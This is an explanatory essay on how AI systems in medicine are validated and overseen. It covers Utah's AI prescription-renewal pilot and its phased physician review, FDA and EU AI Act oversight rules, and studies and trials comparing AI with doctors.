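The rule about names matters because readers use a number's name to decide what to compare it with. Readers who see the word "poll" will trust a number as much as they trust interviews with real people. If the same number is called a model's forecast, they are more likely to compare it with an expert's guess, a standard it might meet.

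The code's rules on validation are less demanding. Researchers should take all reasonable steps to ensure that their results are valid, and disclose at which steps they checked the AI's output. But they may meet the disclosure rule by linking to the platform provider's documentation or stating that the information is unknown. Rothschild and colleagues warn against assuming that a model which performs well in one use will do so in another, so a vendor's test on product reviews is poor evidence for a study of political hostility. They also observe that researchers quickly worried about synthetic responses but adopted AI for labelling and estimation with comparatively little scrutiny. The code would be stronger if it required researchers who use AI-coded data to report how many items people had checked and how often they agreed with the AI. Under the current code, researchers who use human coders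 should already report how many there were and any estimates of their agreement.

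## When may an AI act on its recommendation without an expert's approval?

An expert can approve each AI recommendation before anyone acts on it, review each one afterwards, or review only a sample. Utah plans to use all three in turn with an AI that renews prescriptions. The state announced the pilot, run with the company Doctronic, in January 2026. *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) calls it the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI take part legally in decisions about renewing prescriptions.

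### How the Utah pilot works

A patient whose blood pressure tablets are running out opens an account, proves her identity and photographs the label on the old bottle. The AI compares the label with the records of Surescripts, a national prescription network. It then asks about side effects, new illnesses, other drugs, allergies and laboratory tests, and either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance such as an opioid.

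Utah law normally reserves this decision for licensed professionals. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) explains that the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to a contract. The contract covers about 190 drugs for chronic conditions and sets out three phases:

| Phase | Who is in it | When a physician reviews the AI's decision |
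|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every time, before the pharmacy receives the prescription |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every time, but after the AI has issued the prescription |
| Three | Everyone after that | In a monthly sample of 5% to 10% of renewals |

Some press accounts describe the first phase differently. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, which draws on a Politico report, says doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. But the count is 250 patients in total, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is the signed contract despite its title.

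The contract's drug list uses at least nine classes, so requiring 250 reviews for each class, instead of 250 in total, would have meant at least 2,250 reviews before the AI could act alone. With 250 patients and about 190 drugs, physicians may see some drugs once or not at all.

The contract also lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI. It sets no passing threshold in advance, whereas a proper non-inferiority test would.

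### The licensing board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on regulating doctors, learned of the agreement only after the service went live. On 20 April 2026 it asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, because someone has to check whether the dose still suits the patient and whether new side effects or drug interactions have appeared. A patient who keeps renewing without that check may stay on the wrong treatment for months or years.

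The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter. It said there was no reason to stop, because several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and a physician was still approving every renewal.

That is a good defence of phase one, but the pilot is meant to find out whether the AI can work without such approval. Officials promised that Doctronic would have to demonstrate "consistent safety" before moving to the later phases, but they did not say how much evidence would be enough.

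In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy made a stronger argument in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). Critics wanted Doctronic to consult each patient's full health record before renewing a prescription. The office answered that ordinary renewals often don't meet that standard. Clinics commonly process them in queues, with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. The office also cited an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider; without the AI, some of them may run out of tablets.

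This is the right kind of comparison, but the office conceded its main weakness, which is that a pharmacist or an emergency doctor can talk to the patient face to face, and a patient's history matters most in chronic illness. As a compromise, the office recommended that Doctronic be required to encourage patients to share their records or take a free telehealth appointment, but patients may decline.

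The office justified the compromise partly by saying that the drug list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet in the same memo, it recommends requiring a recent blood test for patients who take chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug that stays on the list. A patient who declines to share her record could still supply the test, but the list alone does not adequately protect patients who take drugs like this one.

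### What the first five months showed

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports, from the state's data sheet, that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. Physicians considered 69% of the AI's referrals appropriate and the rest overcautious.

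Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also gives a figure of 97%. This is the share of recommended renewals that either the first physician or a second one found appropriate. For every 1,000 requests, the two figures work out roughly as follows:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommends renewal, first physician agrees | 655 |
| AI recommends renewal, only the second physician agrees | 43 |
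| AI recommends renewal, neither physician agrees | 22 |
| AI refers the case, physician agrees with the referral | 193 |
| AI refers the case, physician finds it overcautious | 87 |

The 91% better measures how often a physician would have signed the renewal as it stood. The second physician reviewed only the cases the first had not approved, so the 97% could not be lower than the 91%. No second physician reviewed the 655 approved renewals, so it is unknown how many she would have questioned. If the missing laboratory result had arrived before the second review, her approval would show only that the renewal turned out to be safe, not that the AI was right to recommend it without the result.

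The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. They may have judged the cases fairly, but their employer needs high agreement to reach the next phase. The state has since begun an independent review. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the licensing board, reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with one another. That would be a fair standard, but the slides give no figures for either rate.

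The disagreements seem to have been mild. Doctronic rated the risk in the disputed cases as none, minor or minor to moderate. About three months into the pilot, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. An outside team that tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, though the office thought harm to typical users was unlikely.

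### How much can 250 reviews show?

Suppose physicians review 250 renewals and find no serious errors. The true rate of serious errors could be zero, or low enough that none appeared in the 250 cases by chance. A short calculation gives the highest plausible rate.

Let *p* be the true rate. The chance that one renewal has no serious error is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* unrelated renewals all have none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, researchers treat a rate as implausible if it would produce a result this good less than 5% of the time. The highest plausible rate is therefore the one for which

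(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. This leaves *n* × *p* ≈ 3, or

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 250 renewals, the highest plausible rate is 3 / 250, or 1.2%. The last column of the table applies each limit to 100,000 renewals.

| Reviews with no serious error | Highest plausible rate | Serious errors at that rate in 100,000 renewals |
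|---|---|---|
| 250 (phase one) | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,250 (phases one and two) | 0.24% | 240 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The AI might make no serious errors, but finding none in phase one would not rule out 1,200 of them.

The real limit for phase one is probably higher than 1.2%. If each patient asks for one drug and the AI recommends renewal for 72% of patients, physicians will see only 180 recommended renewals, and the limit rises to about 1.7%. The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise every serious error, but the trials with planted errors give little reason to expect this. If reviewers recognise 60% of serious errors, 250 reviews count as only 150, and the limit is 2%.

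The first patients to sign up may also differ from later ones, perhaps by being younger or better at describing their health. The AI may change too, since the contract provides for regular updates. An update that alters how the AI handles kidney disease, for example, makes the earlier reviews weaker evidence about its recommendations for patients with that disease.

A single limit for all drugs can hide a higher risk for some of them. Suppose that 12 of the 250 patients take blood thinners. If the AI makes no serious error with any of them, its true rate of serious errors for blood thinners could still be as high as 22% by the exact formula. The rule of three gives 25%, but it is less accurate for small samples. Keeping each class in phase one until it had its own 250 reviews, as some press accounts described, would have lowered the upper limit to 1.2%.

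#### What sampling can and cannot do

Approval in phase one can stop an error before it reaches the patient. Review in phase two may happen soon enough for someone to call the patient and correct the prescription. In phase three, most renewals get no review. If physicians read 5% to 10% of renewals chosen at random, they will on average see one of every 10 to 20 serious errors the AI makes.

Sampling is still useful for measuring how well the system works and whether it is getting worse. If physicians read 10,000 of 100,000 renewals and found no serious errors, the highest plausible rate of serious errors would be 0.03%. But sampling protects few of the patients whose renewals are wrong, so it suits drugs for which an occasional error does little damage. For other drugs, the AI needs another safeguard, such as a rule that sends every patient with unusual bruising to a physician.

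### Why agreement does not establish safety

In a June 2026 letter, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the licensing board to oppose autonomous renewals until independent evidence supports them. It argued that concordance rates alone do not show that the tool is safe to use without a physician. It also warned of automation bias among the physicians who review the AI's decisions.

The way Utah measured agreement supports the objection. The physicians used information that the AI had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate. Suppose a patient's kidneys have started to fail and the AI never asks about her recent blood test. The AI recommends renewal, the physician sees nothing wrong in the notes, and the case counts as a success.

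Disagreement can be equally hard to interpret. A cautious physician who asks for one more test before renewing an allergy spray lowers the agreement rate as much as one who stops a dangerous prescription. A 91% agreement rate could therefore reflect a safe system with fussy reviewers or an unsafe one with lenient reviewers.

Doctronic's earlier evidence has a similar weakness. In its proposal to the state, the company cited its own study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which its AI and the clinicians had the same leading diagnosis in 81% of cases and matching treatment plans in 99.2%. So in at least 18% of cases, the plans counted as matching although the diagnoses differed. Different illnesses can have the same treatment, but such a loose measure could also miss important differences. The study didn't test renewals either.

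The college wants evaluations to check for clinically significant problems that the AI misses, medication errors, wrong approvals and refusals, and unequal effects on underserved groups. Independent physicians could decide the same requests using full health records, without seeing the AI's answer. Researchers could add invented patients with a hidden reason not to renew their prescription, and count how many the AI approves. They could also follow real patients for a few months to see who is hospitalized and who runs out of medicine.

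The test should include doctors who do routine renewals, because supporters of the pilot could fairly reply that nobody tests those renewals this way. If busy clinics miss more hidden problems than the AI does, that would be a much better argument for autonomy than the AI's 91% agreement with Doctronic's own staff.

### The pilot's present status

The state kept the pilot but tightened it. In its May memo, the office recommended removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list and adding questions about bleeding for patients on blood thinners. It also proposed deleting a clause in Doctronic's terms of service under which the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". By November, the state had dropped two drugs, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

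After five months, physicians were still approving every renewal. Phase one covers 250 patients, so the published results probably come from at most that many, unless the state extended the phase. The agreement took effect in late October 2025 for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more. HealthDay reported on 4 November 2026 that the state kept the programme after the board's protest, but didn't mention an extension.

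Utah has approved similar pilots. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes one in which August AI will also renew existing prescriptions. Another company, Nolla Health, began offering AI-written prescriptions for acne creams and gels in October 2026. Physicians approve the prescriptions in advance for the first 100 patients, review them weekly for the next 400, and then check at least 10% each month.

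Finding no errors in 100 patients would still leave a plausible error rate of up to 3%. Under the principle of proportionality, that rate is easier to accept for a cream that may irritate the skin than for a blood thinner. Nolla also met the licensing board before it was approved, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. These two steps answer two of the main complaints about the Doctronic pilot.

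### The FDA's test: can a professional review the basis?

A state can waive only its own rules, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software, throughout the United States. In July, Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the agency had signalled it did not plan to intervene in Utah. Doctronic can therefore continue for now, but this doesn't mean that the FDA has found the system safe.

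Federal law exempts some software that supports clinical decisions from regulation as a device. The FDA explained how it interprets the exemption in its January 2026 guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*. The software must meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's history or a treatment guideline.
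3. It gives recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment to a healthcare professional.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on the software.

The rule's fourth criterion requires that the expert be able to judge the recommendation for themselves. A program that suggests an antibiotic might qualify if it also shows the patient's test results and the relevant guideline, but not if it names the antibiotic without explanation.

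The FDA relaxed its approach to single recommendations in its 2026 guidance. Under the 2022 version, software that gave one specific answer instead of a list of options generally fell outside the exemption. The FDA now says that it does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Developers therefore don't have to add bad alternatives to a sensible answer. But seeing a list reminds the doctor that there is a choice, and someone has to decide that only one option is appropriate before the doctor sees the recommendation.

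The exemption does not cover time-critical decisions. If a software alert indicates that a patient may collapse within minutes, the doctor has no time to examine the software's reasoning, even if the screen shows it clearly.

The criterion requires only that a professional be able to carry out a review, so a tool can meet it by showing its sources even if most doctors never open them. It is harder to judge whether a language model meets the criterion, because a fluent explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

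The exemption doesn't cover advice given directly to patients, and the guidance leaves open how the FDA will treat consumer chatbots. Protection is therefore least clear for the people who are least able to check a recommendation. The exemption also doesn't cover an AI that renews prescriptions on its own, because no professional reviews the recommendation before it takes effect.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

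The European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, override or ignore a recommendation, and stop the system. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

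The Act does not generally require a person to approve each output. Oversight must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it. Checking a sample of outputs might therefore be enough for some uses, although other laws, such as those on who may prescribe drugs, would still apply. The Act also requires that overseers have authority and support, which would help an insurance doctor who may overrule an algorithm in theory but has no time to do so. But it does not require a hospital to show how many planted errors its reviewers catch, so their checks could still be nominal.

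The EU has postponed these duties until 2 August 2028 for AI in products, such as medical devices, that already need an independent safety assessment under other EU laws. This includes most software for diagnosis or treatment. The duties apply from 2 December 2027 to a separate list of sensitive uses, such as deciding who is eligible for public benefits. Existing rules on medical devices continue to apply in the meantime.

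### What authors have to disclose

Regulators, doctors and patients can judge a system's evidence only if researchers describe their tests fully. Research groups have written reporting guidelines for this purpose, and four are especially relevant here:

| Guideline | Type of study | What authors should disclose |
|---|---|---|
| DECIDE-AI | Early use of AI decision support by clinicians | Who the users were, how often they followed or overrode the AI, errors, and changes to the system during the study |
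| TRIPOD-LLM | Development or testing of language models in healthcare | The model's version, data, prompts and settings, and how people assessed its output |
| STARD-AI | Accuracy of AI in diagnosis | The reference standard, the source of the test data, and differences in performance between groups |
| CHART | Chatbots that give health advice | The exact chatbot, the date and wording of the questions, and how graders defined a good answer |

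These guidelines cover what authors report, not how well a system must perform, so a study can follow every item and still describe a dangerous product. Following them does help readers tell whether the product is dangerous. TechTarget's account of the Utah results makes this harder because it gives percentages without the number of renewals. If the 91% agreement came from 100 renewals, the true rate could plausibly be from 84% to 95%, compared with 89% to 93% if it came from 1,000.

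## What does validation mean when the AI outscores the experts?

Utah's physicians mark an AI's decisions as right or wrong, which makes sense as long as they know better than the AI. In several recent studies, an AI scored higher than doctors who took the same test, which makes it less obvious that doctors should judge the AI rather than the reverse.

### Emergency patients in Boston

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) published the best-known of these comparisons, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, in *Science*. They gave OpenAI's o1 and two senior doctors the records available at three stages of 76 patients' emergency visits. At each stage, o1 and the doctors listed up to five possible diagnoses. The table shows how often a list included the right diagnosis or one very close to it.

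| Stage | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 51 (67.1%) | 42 (55.3%) | 38 (50.0%) |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 55 (72.4%) | 47 (61.8%) | 40 (52.6%) |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 62 (81.6%) | 60 (78.9%) | 53 (69.7%) |

The researchers found significant differences at the first two stages but not at the third. On admission, o1 led the better doctor by two cases, while the two doctors were seven cases apart. Two doctors are too few to show how o1 compares with doctors in general.

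*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, describes the methods in more detail. Two other internists read each patient's whole record, including later visits, and agreed on the final diagnosis. They then graded the lists, after a program had put them all into one format. The blinding worked, since one grader answered "can't tell" for 84% of the lists and the other for 94%. But the graders gave the same score only 54% of the time (kappa 0.51) before settling their differences.

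The two doctors in the comparison were internists, not emergency specialists. Like o1, they couldn't see the patient, ask a question or order a test, although in a hospital a doctor can examine the patient and o1 can't. The later records also included the treating doctors' reasoning, so o1 was giving a second opinion on their work. Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior authors, told Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, that models are very good at integrating information a physician has gathered, but not at the rest of the diagnostic process.

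All the patients had gone on to a general ward or intensive care, so the study can't show whether o1 would have caught serious illness in people emergency doctors sent home, or how often it would have raised false alarms about them. It also didn't measure treatment, unnecessary tests or patients' health. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield adds that nobody analysed which patients the model failed, for example whether it did worse with older people or those who don't speak English.

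The paper also reports five experiments on written cases, using an earlier version, o1-preview. On five cases about managing a patient's care, o1-preview's median score was 89%, compared with 34% for doctors using ordinary references. The doctors' scores came from an earlier study, so different graders may explain part of this gap. allenlimd argues in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that the gap can't be cleanly attributed to a better model. On another set of cases, o1-preview was not significantly better than doctors at listing the most dangerous diagnoses to miss.

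### Virtual visits at Cedars-Sinai

*Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, by Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, examined 461 real visits to an online urgent-care clinic in Los Angeles. An AI made by K Health asked each patient about 25 questions by chat, read their medical record and recommended a diagnosis and treatment. A doctor then spoke to the patient by video. Doctors could scroll down to see the AI's advice, but nobody knows how many did.

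Physician raters called the AI's recommendations optimal in 77.1% of visits and the doctors' in 67.1%. They rated the two equally in 68% of visits, the AI higher in 21% and the doctor higher in 11%. They saw potential for harm in 2.8% of the AI's recommendations and 4.6% of the doctors', but the confidence intervals overlap.

These doctors could ask questions and see the patient on screen, so they had more information than the AI. But the raters saw only transcripts, so they couldn't see a red eye or laboured breathing that had influenced a doctor. They also knew which recommendations came from the AI. K Health paid for the study, and its employees took part in the rating.

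Shahriar points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* that the AI and doctor disagreed on 199 visits, and that on 114 of these the first two raters differed so widely that a third had to join them. The paper doesn't report whether these reviews favoured the AI or the doctors. The reported kappa of 0.756 overstates how well the raters agreed independently, because it is based on the final scores, many of which they gave after discussing the case.

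The AI also gave no full recommendation in 133 of 639 visits with complete records, because it could not determine with enough confidence whether the patient needed an emergency department. The study excluded these visits. Withholding advice may have been sensible, but the doctors still had to decide what to do. If the AI's 77.1% rate of optimal advice holds for all the visits in which it gave advice, it gave optimal advice in about 61% of the 639.

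About two-thirds of the AI's net lead came from urinary symptoms, which made up only a fifth of the sample. The raters often faulted doctors for treating patients without the recommended tests, for example in recurrent urinary infections. Doctors did better when a patient's story changed between the chat and the call. Nobody followed the patients up, so we don't know whether those who went without a recommended test did worse.

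### The physicians' score on HealthBench Professional

Hicks and colleagues also had specialists answer the benchmark's questions, with no time limit. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, the physicians scored 43.7 out of 100, the ordinary version of GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, and GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0. The clinical setup added 10.9 points to the same model's score, more than twice the ordinary version's 4.4-point lead over the physicians.

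Other physicians had written the rubrics. The specialists each wrote a single reply to a written conversation, so they couldn't examine anyone or ask a question and use the answer. The benchmark doesn't measure what happens to a patient after a reply, and it can miss errors in the reply itself.

In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted single medical errors in AI answers and rescored the answers. On HealthBench Professional and two other benchmarks, the score often didn't change. In one example, a hundredfold error in a dose made no noticeable difference. Clinical reviewers of a sample from the original HealthBench judged in 80% of their reviews that the errors would change the diagnosis or treatment. Rubrics worked best when a criterion named the exact fact to check.

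### Why an AI can't outscore the people who set the standard

Experts defined the right answer in all three studies, and the AI still outscored other experts. In the Boston study, it outscored doctors who, unlike the graders, did not know how each case had turned out. But it could not have outscored the graders, because any departure from their diagnosis counted as an error.

Suppose a panel answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right. An AI gets 97 right, including eight of the ten that the panel got wrong. If the panel's answers are the standard, the AI loses points for those eight and for the one question that only it got wrong, so it scores 91%. A program that copied the panel would score 100%, although it would be right only 90% of the time.

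Agreement with experts is a useful test for an AI that is worse than they are. As the AI improves, more of its disagreements with them will be cases in which it is right, but an agreement score counts these the same as its mistakes. Researchers then need to check the AI against answers that don't come from the experts.

### Statistical and clinical prediction

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models, and often dealt with it by predicting events they could later observe. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared forecasts by experts with forecasts by simple formulas, on questions such as who would do well in training or break parole. In nearly all the studies, the formulas did at least as well as the experts.

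Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies comparing formulas with expert judgement in 2000. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formulas were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the experts were clearly better in 6% to 16%. The experts did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview, which weakens the complaint that doctors do worse than formulas only because they can't talk to the patient.

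Meehl also described a case in which the expert should overrule the formula. A formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight because he goes every week, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. No formula includes every rare fact of this kind. The K Health doctors had a similar advantage when a patient told them something new. But experts tend to see such exceptions too often, and overrule the formula when they shouldn't.

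An AI can surpass the experts it learned from. In 1970, Lewis Goldberg fitted a formula to the judgements of each of 29 clinical psychologists, who had used personality tests to decide whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The formulas generally predicted the patients' actual diagnoses more accurately than the psychologists did, because a formula weighs the evidence the same way every time. If Goldberg had used the psychologists' judgements as the standard, this improvement would have counted as error.

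### What the knee X-rays showed

Radiologists usually grade knee arthritis on a five-point scale based on British research from the 1950s. Black patients in the United States report more pain than white patients with the same grade. The extra pain might come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or the scale might miss damage that causes pain.

Pierson and colleagues (2021) trained an algorithm to predict how much pain patients reported from their X-rays, rather than the grade radiologists would give. The radiologists' grade accounted for 9% of the difference in pain between Black and white patients, while the algorithm's score accounted for 43%. The X-rays evidently contained relevant information that the grade left out. An algorithm trained to copy the grade would probably have left it out too, and would have scored well for matching the grade.

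The researchers couldn't say exactly which features of the X-rays the algorithm used, and more than half of the difference remained unexplained. Predicting pain also doesn't show that surgery would relieve it. But patients' reports of their own pain, which a radiologist can't overrule, are a reasonable standard for a measure meant to explain that pain.

### Selective labels

Pierson's team had X-rays and pain reports for everyone because the patients were in a research project. In ordinary hospital records, researchers often see an outcome only for people doctors chose to test or treat. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in 2017.

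Suppose 1,000 people come to a hospital with chest pain. Doctors test 300 of them for a blocked artery. An AI would also have tested 300, but not all the same people. The last two columns show two possibilities, both consistent with the hospital's records.

| Doctors | AI | Patients | Blocked arteries in the records | Truth 1 | Truth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Test | 200 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
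| Test | Don't test | 100 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Don't test | Test | 100 | Unknown | 30 | 1 |
| Don't test | Don't test | 600 | Unknown | 6 | 6 |

In the records, the doctors found all 65 known blocked arteries and the AI would have found 60. The doctors could not have scored less than 100%, because the records include only the blockages they tested for. Under truth 1, the AI would have found 90 of 101 blockages (89%) and the doctors found 65 (64%). Under truth 2, the AI would have found 61 of 72 (85%) and the doctors found 65 (90%).

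A researcher can't assume that the third group resembles the first, in which 30% had a blockage, just because the AI recommended a test for both. The doctors may have had a good reason not to test the third group. Perhaps pressing on the chest reproduced the pain, which points to a strained muscle, but nobody wrote this down.

The hospital could find out by testing a random 50 of the 100 disputed patients. It would expect about 15 blockages under truth 1 and at most one under truth 2. This is ethical only if the test is fairly safe and there is real doubt about who needs it. Otherwise, researchers can track heart attacks among all the patients over the next few months, though they will miss blockages that don't cause one in that time. They can also compare busy and quiet shifts, or strict and lenient doctors, if chance largely decides which shift or doctor a patient gets. Mullainathan and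 Obermeyer (2022) used differences between shifts in a study of heart attacks and concluded that doctors tested too many low-risk patients and too few high-risk ones.

The same problem affects the hotline study in Allegheny County, where social workers assessed only the families that staff had chosen to investigate. Treatment creates a further difficulty, because if a patient recovers after an operation that the AI advised against, the record doesn't show whether he would have recovered without it.

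### Judging the disagreements

When no outcome is available, new experts can judge the cases on which the AI and the first experts differ. They should see any information that has come in since, and both answers in the same format, without knowing which is the AI's. Zeltzer and colleagues did much of this but did not blind the new experts. For labels such as "hostile", which no later event can confirm, a blinded review of this kind may be the best available method.

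The new experts also need to review some cases where everybody agreed, as they did at Cedars-Sinai. Otherwise the AI's score can only rise, as with the second reviews in Utah. New experts may share the old ones' mistaken beliefs. For example, a panel of radiologists trained on the standard knee scale might have accepted its ratings.

Experts can also check an answer they would not have thought of. In one published case that Brodeur and colleagues used, a patient was losing phosphate through the kidneys. o1-preview proposed measuring a hormone called FGF23 and scanning for a tumour that produces it. A doctor who had never considered this could still check it with the blood test. In the real case, the hormone level was high.

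This works when the AI's reasoning leads to something people can test. It is harder when the AI gives only a score, as with the knee X-rays, or when its explanation doesn't reflect how it reached the answer. Checking the AI's sources also has limits. The Decoder reports that on 355 examples, ChatGPT for Clinicians cited the references chosen by three doctors more often than human doctors did. So it can find the expected literature, but it can cite a correct reference and still reach a wrong conclusion, and the literature may not help if the AI has found something new.

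### Trials that measure what happens to patients

A randomised trial can compare what happens to patients with and without the AI, so researchers don't have to decide whether the AI or the experts are right. In Sweden's MASAI trial of breast screening, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score that decided whether one radiologist or two would read it. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

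Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, counted interval cancers, which are cancers missed by screening and found before the next round or within two years. This reduces the selective labels problem, because a missed cancer can be diagnosed later even if no radiologist asked for more tests at screening. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports a rate of 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without, among 105,934 women.

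ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* describes this as a 12% reduction. But the rates correspond to only about 82 and 93 cancers, so the true rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial supports the claim it was designed to test, that AI-supported screening is not unacceptably worse, while needing less of the radiologists' time.

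Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and epocrates reports that it correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups (the specificity). The detection rate also rises when screening finds cancers that would never have caused harm, so the lower number of aggressive and advanced cancers in the AI group over the following two years is more encouraging. The trial has not yet shown whether using AI reduces deaths.

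Penda Health and OpenAI tested a language model that checks clinicians' notes during a visit and warns them of possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) compares clinicians with and without the tool over almost 40,000 visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the visits found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. There was no clear difference in how many patients later said they felt better.

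The two results are compatible, because most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway and a small benefit would be hard to detect. But the tool also prompted clinicians to write fuller notes, and the reviewers judged the visits from those notes, so some of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care.

In a trial in Taiwan, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested an AI that read heart tracings and alerted the doctor when it predicted a high risk of death. Among 15,965 hospital patients, 3.6% of those in the alert group died within 90 days, compared with 4.3% of the others. The confidence interval for the relative reduction ran from 1% to 30%, so the benefit could be very small. A trial that compares death rates can show that an AI is useful without anyone first agreeing that it reads tracings correctly.

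Clinicians still made the decisions in all three trials, so the results support giving them the AI's advice but don't show whose judgement should prevail when the two disagree. Researchers could test this by randomising only the disagreements, following the AI in half and the doctor in the other half. In the chest pain example, that would mean randomising 200 patients instead of 1,000, because the other 800 would get the same decision either way.
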